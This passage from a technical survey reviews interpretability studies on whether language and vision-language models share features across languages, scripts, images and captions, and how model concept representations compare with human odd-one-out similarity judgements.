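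*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with artificial languages. Early in training, the models developed either one representation of a fact for both languages or a separate one for each, depending on the properties of the data. Only the models that developed a single representation early could later recall a fact in a language they had not learned it in. The evidence so far suggests that transformers can share representations across languages and that the training data strongly influence whether they do.

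### Plural, past and feminine in 23 languages

Harrasse and colleagues found that predicting a preposition mostly involves features for one language, but grammar also includes categories that many languages share and mark differently. English and Turkish, for instance, use different endings to distinguish one house from several. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent such categories in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and in the more multilingual Aya-23-8B.

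They used sentences in Aya's 23 languages in which linguists had labelled each word's grammatical properties. For each concept (such as number, gender or tense) in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations at layer 16. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer's activations and used attribution scores to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

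The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured, as in the study of Haiku, by intersection over union. At 50% overlap, two lists of 32 share about 21 features. The dictionary has roughly 33,000 features, so two random lists would rarely share even one. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Some features might influence every probe regardless of concept, which would raise the overlap between languages. To test for this, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the multilingual features for different concepts and found an average overlap of 13.9%. The overlap between masculine and singular was 40.6%, which makes sense because words such as the French *il* express both. The features' specificity therefore varies with the concept, and some features may represent a combination of grammatical categories.

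The team then removed features and measured the probes again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Removing all the multilingual features lowered the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%, so these widely shared features accounted for most of the drop.

This shows what the probes depend on, which may differ from what the model depends on. The researchers chose the features for their influence on the probes, so removing them was bound to worsen the probes' performance. On their project page, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), they make the stronger claim that the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties fell to near chance, but the experiment in the paper measured the probes.

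A second experiment tested the model itself by amplifying one multilingual feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, for example to change the translation from present to past tense. The researchers then ran the translation through the unaltered model and checked whether the probe's prediction had changed. This test is stricter because the feature had to change the translated text, not just the activations given to the probe.

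Adjusting one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical property of the text, and it seldom affected other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, adjusting a single feature usually failed. The researchers had to tune the strength of the adjustment for each concept and language, and strong settings sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text, which suggests that a model may use partly different features to recognise a grammatical category and to express it.

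These features match human categories, but the match was partly guaranteed because the probes were trained on linguists' labels. Searching for features that match a label such as "gender" cannot reveal a grouping that linguists have not named. The categories also differ between languages. A noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in another, and Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German. Brinkmann and colleagues expect the shared concepts to be biased towards the way English handles them.

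The overlap was about the same in Llama and Aya for most concepts, and the team concluded that a balanced training mixture may be unnecessary when there is enough text. The two models differ in much besides their training mixture, so the comparison only suggests this. The findings on prepositions are easier to reconcile with this study, because a category such as "plural" can be common to many languages, while the choice of "of" after "piece" is a convention of English.

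### Serbian in two alphabets

Translations never match perfectly, because word order, grammar and shades of meaning differ between languages. Serbian allows a more controlled comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one to the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used this to change the tokens while keeping the words and their meaning the same.

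The test set had 30 groups, each with an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, all in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used published sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features at three or four layers of each model. The table gives the overlap between the features active on the last token of each sentence, again as intersection over union, averaged over all models and layers.

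| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The same original in both scripts | 0.58 |
| The same paraphrase in both scripts | 0.59 |
| Original and paraphrase in one script (including English) | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences in different Serbian scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The overlap between scripts is about twice the baseline for unrelated sentences. A model might have memorised matching texts, because many websites could publish the same text in both scripts. Karne therefore compared an original in one script with a paraphrase in the other, a pairing that is rare in training data. The overlap fell to 0.47 but stayed well above the baseline.

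Changing the script altered the features less than paraphrasing did, and Karne concludes from this that the features represent meaning more than written form. But a paraphrase also keeps the meaning, so features that tracked meaning alone would overlap as much for a paraphrase as for the same sentence in the other script. Many of the shared features may instead represent particular Serbian words, regardless of script. Such features are invariant, but less abstract than features for concepts shared by Serbian and English. Karne did not report the overlap between a Serbian sentence and its English translation among the main results.

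The overlap for identical sentences in the two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the baseline for unrelated sentences in the two scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap therefore grew from 0.08 to 0.44. This comparison adds to the one between Haiku and a smaller model because all five models come from one family and Karne used dictionaries of the same size for each.

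Thirty groups of sentences is a small sample, and the last token of a sentence may not represent the whole sentence. If the sentences end with a full stop, that token is the same in both scripts, which would raise both the baselines and the main result. Karne did not change any features, so the study does not test whether the models use the shared ones.

### Solving the same problem in six languages

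Language models might share representations across languages more easily for single words and short sentences than for a chain of reasoning. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five open models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model wrote its own solution in each language. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the original 250.

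They trained sparse autoencoders with exactly 128 active features per token. For every pair of languages, they measured what share of the 128 features was active in both solutions to the same problem, at the same distance from the end of the reasoning. This share varied widely between models.

| Model | Features shared between languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% |
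| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

The ranges cover different layers. In Qwen, sharing rose steadily with depth, while in Llama it stayed low throughout. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than size, but they tested only one model from each family other than Qwen, and the families also differ in training data. Llama's dictionary was also trained on 0.79 million activations and Qwen3-4B's on 5.42 million, so the dictionaries are not equally good.

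Llama's low figure seems to conflict with the many studies that found shared representations in Llama models, but differences in method could explain much of this. Brinkmann and colleagues looked only at the features most relevant to one concept, while Bogdanov and Huang counted every active feature. Bogdanov and Huang also compared solutions that each model had written separately in each language. The fiftieth token from the end might be a number in the German solution and a verb in the Russian one, and few features would then match even if the model reasoned in the same way.

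To test causal use, the researchers took the features active in both solutions and replaced their values in one language with the values from the other. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Because some models share many more features than others, they calculated the disruption per shared feature:

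$$D = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cross}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{same}}}{n}$$

Here KL_cross is the average change after a swap between languages, KL_same is the average change after a swap within one language, and *n* is the average number of features swapped. A low score means the two languages' feature values are nearly interchangeable.

In 25 of 28 comparisons, swapping feature values between two solutions to the same problem did less damage than using values from a different problem or shuffled values, so many of the shared features carry information about the problem. One of the exceptions was Gemma with its ordinary dictionary, where values from a different problem did no more damage than values from the same problem. Gemma shares about 90% of its features whatever the problem, so this high overlap is weak evidence of shared reasoning.

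Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of autoencoders, rewarding them for using similar features on the same problem in every language. These made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer. Swaps became less disruptive at all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but at only 14 of 37 in Llama and Phi, and they became more disruptive at all 16 in Gemma. Two languages can therefore activate similar features without those features serving the same function, which weakens the evidence from every study that measures only overlap, including Karne's and the paragraph test on Haiku.

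The researchers found that few of the most consistently shared features concerned mathematics. Most marked the structure of the text, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer. These features are invariant across languages and easy to understand, but they could produce a high multilingual score even if the model does arithmetic differently in Russian and Spanish.

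### Neurons and features for one language

Other work has focused on what languages do not share. Bogdanov and Huang cite Tang and colleagues (2024) and Kojima and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons specific to one language can steer a model's output language, and Deng and colleagues (2025), who identified language-specific features with sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues also found language neurons in Llama 3.1.

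Language-specific neurons are compatible with shared concepts. Haiku, for example, combines language-specific features with shared concept features to produce *grand*. Only separate French and English features for the same concept would be evidence against sharing, and counting language-specific neurons does not distinguish between these cases.

Harrasse and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by training a multilingual model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and checking which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where the altered features made words in the target language more likely. The models seem to have improved mainly at turning shared representations into words. Their preposition circuits are more likely to be separate for each language, since they used mostly one language's features from beginning to end.

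Shared features may also be less useful than they appear. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports an attempt to encourage sharing by randomly replacing words in the training text with their translations. The researchers varied how many documents they mixed and how many words they replaced. Their measure of how well knowledge carried over between languages ranged from −1.2% to 2.2%, compared with 0.9% for ordinary training. Aligning words may not be enough for a model to use in one language what it has learned in another.

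Training a model on a second language can change its concepts in the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 310-million-parameter models trained on English alone with models of the same size trained on English and a second language. The study aligned the models' representations on familiar English words, then checked where new English concepts fell along 50 hand-written contrasts in meaning. The second language shifted these positions by more than the usual variation between English-only models, and the shift was largest, on average, in the middle layers. The study trained each bilingual model only once and did not test whether its output changed. If the result holds in larger models, one language most affects the concepts of another in the layers with the most shared features.

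## One concept, separate image and text features in vision-language models

A multilingual language model processes every language with the same layers. CLIP and similar models have separate encoders for images and captions, and only the outputs share a space. In that space, ordinary sparse autoencoders mostly find features that respond to images or to captions, but not to both, even though training pulls matching outputs together. Researchers disagree about how much of this split comes from the models and how much from the autoencoders.

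### Why images and captions stay apart

An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image embeddings occupy one region of the shared space and caption embeddings another. Researchers call this separation, which Liang and colleagues described in 2022, the modality gap. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of embeddings in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, and found that the embeddings of two images or two captions were, on average, more alike than those of an image and a caption.

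The gap can survive training because the contrastive loss depends only on the differences between similarities. Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first represents dogs, the second represents boats, and the third is positive for images and negative for captions.

| Input | Embedding | Similarity to the dog photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1 |
| Caption about a dog | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.28 |
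| Photograph of a boat | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| Caption about a boat | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.36 |

The dog photograph is more similar to the boat photograph than to its own caption. But the loss compares the dog photograph only with captions, and its similarity to the right caption is 0.64 higher than to the wrong one. This difference would be the same without the third number, so removing the gap would not lower the loss.

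This explains how a gap can persist but not how it begins. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed causes, including the narrow cone that each encoder's outputs occupy, the dynamics of contrastive training and mismatched pairs in the data.

### Scoring features by modality

Papadimitriou and her colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings from the COCO photographs and captions. They then gave each feature a modality score. If *ā*ᵢ is the average activation of feature *i* over all inputs of one kind, including those on which it is silent, the score is

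$$m_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

A feature that fires only on images scores 1, and one that fires only on text scores 0. Suppose a bicycle feature fires with strength 2 on 3% of images and 1% of captions. Its average activation is 0.06 on images and 0.02 on captions, so it scores 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75.

The score measures how much a feature fires on images and on text, but not which concepts it fires for. A feature that fires for dogs in photographs and taxes in captions could score 0.5. Captions also leave out much of what a photograph shows, so a feature that represents traffic lights equally well in both could score far above 0.5.

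In all four models, most scores were near 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Papadimitriou and colleagues show the distribution and say that almost all the features serve one modality, but don't give a percentage. The split was even sharper when they weighted each feature by its average activation, or "energy". In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the total energy. These features changed little when the team retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points or varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5, so the split is unlikely to result from a single training run or unbalanced data.

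A feature can fire only on images or only on text without representing the modality itself. The team tested how well each feature's direction, used alone, separated images from captions. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although the features with the most energy tended to do well.

The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder exaggerating a small difference in the model. Their version keeps only the highest activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a direction gives a value of 1.2 for photographs of surfboards and 1.0 for captions about them, and only values above 1.1 are kept. The feature would have a modality score of 1, even though the model represents surfboards along almost the same direction in both cases.

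To find image and text features that work together, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score. For image feature *i* and text feature *j*, it is

$$B_{ij} = \overline{a_i^{\,\text{image}}\, a_j^{\,\text{text}}}\;\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

where the bar means an average over matching images and captions. The score is high when both features fire strongly on the same pairs and point in similar directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, was linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The score has no correction for how common a feature is, so two features that are nearly always active could score highly without sharing a meaning. It also measures association, not causal use.

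### Two directions for baseball

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the split reflects a real difference in the models. Again using COCO, they studied CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. For each model, they trained one sparse autoencoder on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings, so that neither kind of input could influence the other's features.

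For every pair of image and text features, they calculated the correlation between the two features' activations over matching images and captions. They took a high correlation as a sign that both features represent the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the features' directions. If the model used one direction for each concept, highly correlated features should have a distance near 0.

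More strongly correlated features pointed in more similar directions, but the distances between those directions did not approach 0 even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher. In CLIP, two features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Two features for police officers were 60 degrees apart. Unrelated directions in a space this large are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so the paired directions are related but far from identical. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

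Some of the distance may come from the autoencoders. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their autoencoder on the same embeddings, the matched features had an average similarity of 0.16, though the 512 with the most energy reached 0.92. A useful control for Lee's test would be to train two image dictionaries from different starting points and measure the distance between their baseball features. Only the image-text distance beyond that baseline would be evidence of a difference between images and text.

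Lee and colleagues also prove that if the average similarity between an image and its caption is below 1, at least one concept must have separate image and text directions. The proof assumes that the image and caption contain exactly the same concepts to the same degree. Real captions omit most of what a photograph shows, which would lower the similarity even if every shared concept had a single direction. The measured distances are therefore better evidence for separate directions than the proof is.

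If the directions do differ, an autoencoder that has to use one feature for both loses information. For a concept whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, the best compromise is the direction halfway between them, and the share of the concept's squared activation that it fails to reconstruct is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

For the baseball features, ρ is 0.58, so the loss is 21%. An autoencoder with enough features can avoid this loss by using two features for the concept, which ordinary training rewards.

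To fix this, the team kept the two dictionaries separate and matched their features afterwards. An algorithm paired each image feature with one text feature to maximize the total correlation. This renumbered the text features without changing their directions. To test the pairing, the researchers matched photographs with captions by comparing their feature activations instead of their embeddings. The table gives results for a CLIP model with 32 active features per input. All the methods had the same total number of parameters.

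| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Right caption first | Right image first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, rewarded for similar activations on matching pairs | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, penalised for using different features on matching pairs | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
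| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The unmatched dictionaries fail because feature 12 in one is unrelated to feature 12 in the other. Matching the features more than doubles the best result from a shared dictionary for finding captions and images. The comparison with the plain shared dictionary is not quite fair, because the other methods are trained using information about which caption belongs to which image and it is not. The advantage also nearly disappeared in a larger OpenCLIP model, where matched dictionaries ranked the right caption first for 27.4% of images and the plain shared dictionary did so for 26.5%. On ImageNet, the plain shared dictionary did better in that model, scoring 50.9% to the matched dictionaries' 42.4%.

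A further test supports the matching of image and text features. For each of 80 kinds of object, the team found the text feature most associated with captions mentioning the object, then added the direction of the matching image feature to the embeddings of photographs without the object. This moved the embeddings closer to those of photographs with the object, and did so more reliably than with the shared dictionaries. The paired features therefore seem to represent the same object, whatever the angle between them.

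### Taking an embedding apart one feature at a time

An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing, finds more features that respond to both images and text (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025, *From Flat to Hierarchical*). An ordinary encoder calculates all the activations at once. Matching pursuit instead selects the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder for a set number of steps.

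Costa and her colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on equal numbers of COCO images and captions. Features from the ordinary autoencoders again had modality scores near 0 or 1. With matching pursuit, the distribution was much flatter, with many features scoring in the middle. The main results were for CLIP, but the other three models that Papadimitriou's team had studied gave similar results.

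The researchers suggest that once matching pursuit has subtracted what is specific to images or text, the remainder is mostly what the two share. In the three-number example, subtracting an "image" feature from the dog photograph and a "caption" feature from its caption leaves (0.8, 0, 0) in both cases, so one dog feature can account for both remainders.

This is good evidence that the split between image and text features depends partly on the autoencoder, because the models and the modality score were the same as in the earlier study. It doesn't show that features with intermediate scores represent the same concept in images and text, since the score doesn't measure meaning. Costa and colleagues do not claim that their autoencoder is better in general, and they warn that it may work poorly for some kinds of structure.

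Dhimoïla and colleagues combined matching pursuit with the assumption that a feature representing a concept in both modalities should have the same average squared activation for images and text. During training, they added a small reward for similar activations on matching images and captions. In a simulation where they knew the correct features, the reward helped when each shared concept had one direction. It made no difference when each had two, so it did not create shared features where none existed.

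The team then trained dictionaries on a million embeddings from each of six models. Most of the features responded to both images and text and had moderate energy. A few features that responded to only one of the two had very high energy and behaved like a constant label for "image" or "text". Other single-modality features represented things like badly cropped pictures or patterns in written names.

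The researchers measured how much of the alignment between images and text came from features that respond to both, and how much came from the rest. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the features that respond to both contributed more. The last column shows how much retrieval worsened when the researchers removed all the single-modality features, with 0 meaning no loss.

| Model | Ratio without the reward | Ratio with the reward | Loss after removal, with the reward |
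|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (small) | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.125 |
| CLIP (large) | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP (small) | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP (large) | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | −0.006 |

The ratio rises more than tenfold only in the small CLIP model, although the paper describes this increase as holding across models. The paper also claims that features responding to both modalities carry the entire alignment signal. The removal results support this fairly well for five of the models, although a ratio of 1.48 suggests that single-modality features still contribute a good deal in SigLIP2. Removing single-modality features did some damage in the small CLIP model.

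Removing the single-modality features also nearly closed the modality gap. An older method shifts the image and text embeddings to a common centre, but this leaves the two groups with different shapes and makes retrieval worse. Dhimoïla and colleagues also used text to edit image embeddings. Adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby picture should give the embedding of a sapphire picture. The ordinary sum is far from any real image because it also includes whatever marks the phrase as text. When the team added only the phrase's features that respond to both modalities, the result stayed closer to real images in all six models.

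### Where the findings conflict

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in terminology. Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish between the inputs on which a feature fires and the information it carries. For example, the surfboard feature in Papadimitriou's study fires only on images, but its direction may mostly represent surfboards. Papadimitriou and colleagues call linked image and text features aligned because their directions, even when 55 degrees apart, are more similar than those of unrelated features. Lee and colleagues call such features different because their directions are not identical.

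The studies disagree about what connects images with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the connection to pairs of single-modality features, while Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute it to features that respond to both. If the second team removed all the single-modality features from the first team's dictionaries, hardly any of the embedding would remain, because those features hold almost all the energy. The second team's removal result therefore depends on how the dictionary divides the embedding. Thomas Fel co-wrote both studies and the paper on matching pursuit.

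Lee and Dhimoïla also disagree about whether a shared concept has one direction. Lee and colleagues tried the reward for similar activations and found that it did not help. However, they added it to an ordinary autoencoder, not to the kind based on matching pursuit that Dhimoïla's team had used. Dhimoïla's dictionaries left between 12% and 26% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, and differences in direction could account for part of that.

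Different dictionaries can also describe the same embedding. The dog photograph in the example equals a "photograph of a dog" feature along (0.8, 0, 0.6), but it also equals 0.8 times a "dog" feature plus 0.6 times an "image" feature. The first dictionary would have separate dog features for images and text, while the second would have a shared one. Both reconstruct the embedding exactly, so reconstruction accuracy cannot be used to choose between them. This ambiguity may not explain all of Lee's distances, because the dictionaries in that study include constant terms that can absorb an offset common to all images. Training both kinds of autoencoder on separate and combined embeddings from the same model, then comparing the distances, would help settle the question.

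### Typed captions and pictures of words

This is consistent with what Goh and colleagues found in CLIP in 2021. Their multimodal neurons are in the vision encoder and respond to both photographs and pictures of words, whereas the modality score compares images with typed captions. A feature in the shared space that responded to photographs and pictures of words but not to captions would score 1, which counts as a single modality, even though it would be multimodal in the 2021 sense.

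The gap limits what the neurons show about CLIP as a whole, because the vision encoder can group a thing with its written name in an image even if the complete model represents typed text in another region. Claude 3 Sonnet is a different kind of model, in which images and text pass through the same middle layers, and photographs activated features from a dictionary trained only on text. Lee and Dhimoïla both leave open whether their results apply to models built in other ways.

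### How closely image features keep to one concept

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) studied the specificity of features on the image side of CLIP, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their monosemanticity score is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. If *a*ₙ is the feature's activation on image *n*, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate vision model, the score is the weighted average

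$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a feature that fires on few images could never reach the high scores the paper reports. Suppose a feature activates at 1 on two photographs of parrots and at 0.1 on one of a ruler. If the parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph, the score is 0.92/1.2, or about 0.77.

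To compare the score with human judgement, the team showed people two sets of images and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores were almost equal and 94% when they were very different. People judged how alike the pictures were, so the study does not test whether the features match human categories.

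The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 at every layer tested. An ordinary dictionary with the same number of features had a best score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer, and one with 64 times as many reached 1.00. These are the highest scores in each dictionary, and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain one high-scoring feature. A feature that fires only on a few nearly identical pictures could also score close to 1 without representing a useful concept.

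Pach and colleagues then used such features to change the answers of LLaVA, which uses CLIP's vision encoder. They inserted the autoencoder near the end of that encoder and set one feature to a chosen value for every patch of the image, without changing LLaVA's connecting layer or language model. They report that this could make a concept appear in or disappear from LLaVA's answers.

The autoencoder learned only from images, so its features are image features, yet they can control what LLaVA writes. A feature therefore doesn't have to respond to text to affect a model's words. In LLaVA, the connecting layer and the language model link these features to words, without using CLIP's text encoder.

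## Model representations against human similarity judgements

The strong hope depends on whether networks group things as people do. Pach and colleagues did not test this in their comparison with human judgement. Psychologists have long had methods for studying how people group things, and several teams have now applied them to neural networks.

### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. In an example from *VICE* (2022), the objects are a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picking the flamingo means judging the suit and the car to be the most similar pair. Nobody tells the person what kind of similarity counts, so the third object provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) notes that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third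 object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

The standard set has 1,854 objects, which make about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Some 12,000 people have judged 4.7 million of them, or 0.44%. From these choices, a program works out a list of numbers for each object. If **x**ᵢ is the list for object *i*, the probability that someone pairs *i* with *j* when the third object is *k* is

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j}+e^{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_k}}$$

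The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the choices people made are as probable as possible. It allows no negative numbers and favours zeros, so that a few properties describe each object. Each position in the list is a dimension, and researchers name it after the objects that score highest on it. Suppose the program has found three dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
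|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The similarity of tomato and milk is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the table has a similarity of 0 to both. The table is therefore the odd one out with a probability of 4.48/(4.48 + 1 + 1), or 69%. If wine replaces the table, the similarities are 2.5 for milk and wine, 1.5 for tomato and milk, and 0.75 for tomato and wine. The tomato is then the odd one out with a probability of 12.18/(12.18 + 4.48 + 2.12), or 65%.

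The choices alone do not determine these dimensions. Rotating the food and drink axes by 45 degrees changes the first two numbers for tomato, milk and wine to about (1.06, 1.06), (0, 1.41) and (−1.06, 1.77), but every similarity stays the same. The new axes would be hard to name. The rule against negative numbers excludes this version because of wine's −1.06, and the preference for zeros discourages others. Dimensions that are easy to name are therefore partly a result of the method's assumptions, for people as well as for models.

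### The same triplets for ChatGPT and Gemini

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the 4.7 million triplets to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and ChatGPT-3.5, both now several generations old. Gemini received photographs, as the human participants had. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take images, so it received each object's name with a short description from WordNet, Google or Wikipedia. The team then recovered dimensions from each model's choices.

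| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Best possible prediction | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Dimensions that were easy to name | 62 of 66 | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% |

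The first row shows how well each set of dimensions predicts the choices of the system it came from, with chance at 33.3%. Prediction cannot be perfect because neither people nor models always give the same answer to the same triplet. A close match means a correlation above 0.4. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to equal the number from an earlier study of people, so the shared total is not a finding.

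Most of the models' dimensions had obvious labels, such as food, animals or vehicles. The method alone doesn't explain this, because the dimensions that Du and colleagues derived from random representations made no sense. The single labels are a simplification, since Du and colleagues acknowledge that each dimension combines several attributes.

The models' dimensions are recognisable human concepts, but they do not always divide the objects where people's judgements do. People had separate dimensions for white, red and black, which neither model had. ChatGPT separated livestock from wild animals and fruit from vegetables, while people's choices reflected broader groups. People know what a vegetable is, but they seem to rely on the distinction less when they compare objects in general. Gemini had a dimension for insects that combined two human ones, "animal-related" and "disgusting".

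ChatGPT's lack of colours is consistent with the findings of *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared ratings from models and people for about 4,442 words. Language models' ratings were close to people's on properties that do not involve the senses or movement, and furthest from them on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual properties.

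Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The models had not judged these scenes, so the team trained a predictor for each dimension to estimate how highly a scene would score on it. They checked whether scenes with similar scores also produced similar brain activity. The dimensions from people and from Gemini matched brain activity best, especially in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. On one measure across the whole brain, ChatGPT's dimensions scored about 60% as high as the human dimensions, and Gemini's about 85%.

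*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models and brains converge on similar representations. The brain data make it less likely that the match is specific to one laboratory task. But the scores came from the added predictors, so some of the match may come from what the predictors picked up in the photographs rather than from the language models.

### Answers compared with activations

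Human writing contains many descriptions and comparisons of everyday objects, so a model trained on it could learn which answers people would give without grouping the objects in the same way internally. Du and colleagues could not inspect the activations of ChatGPT or Gemini, but they checked for this in two open models, using 48 typical objects.

| Model | Answers vs. own activations | Answers vs. people | Activations vs. people |
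|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Each figure is a correlation between two sets of similarities. Qwen's answers matched human judgements far better than its activations did, as expected if a model can give human-like answers without human-like features. However, the activations came from the end of the image encoder, before the language model had processed them, and later layers might match human judgements better. The result shows that a model's answers cannot be used as a direct reading of its image features, but it does not show which features produce the answers.

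*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured the similarity of concepts using lists of properties, choices among three items, and ratings of pairs. People's three sets of similarities agreed with one another. GPT-3's choices among three items accounted for 80% of the variance in the corresponding human similarities, so it looked very human on that task. But its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half the variance in its own results from the other two tasks. If GPT-3 had used one stable set of concept features for all three tasks, the results should have agreed better. Du and colleagues used only one task, so their design cannot detect this kind of inconsistency.

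Researchers can avoid this problem by computing similarities from a language model's internal representations instead of its answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) did this for the same set of objects. The similarities predicted people's choices, but fell short of the limit of about 68% set by disagreement between people.

### Choices computed inside an image network

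Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, also worked from activations. They ran 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects through VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and took the activations in its second-to-last layer. In each of 20 million triplets of photographs, they treated the two whose activations had the largest dot product as the most similar pair and the third as the odd one out.

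The study recovered 70 dimensions from VGG-16's choices and 68 from the human ones. Earlier researchers had found 66 in the same human data with a different version of the method, so the exact number means little. A weighted sum of VGG-16's activations explained more than 75% of the variance in each of its dimensions. The dimensions are therefore close to directions in the layer, which makes them features in the usual sense. The network also has no separate process for producing answers that could obscure them.

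Two raters judged whether each dimension concerned meaning, visual properties or both, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as "food-related". VGG-16's were more often visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties. CLIP did so less, which fits the idea that training on captions brings a vision encoder's representations closer to the categories in language. The raters were members of the study's own laboratory, but an automatic measure of meaning gave a similar result.

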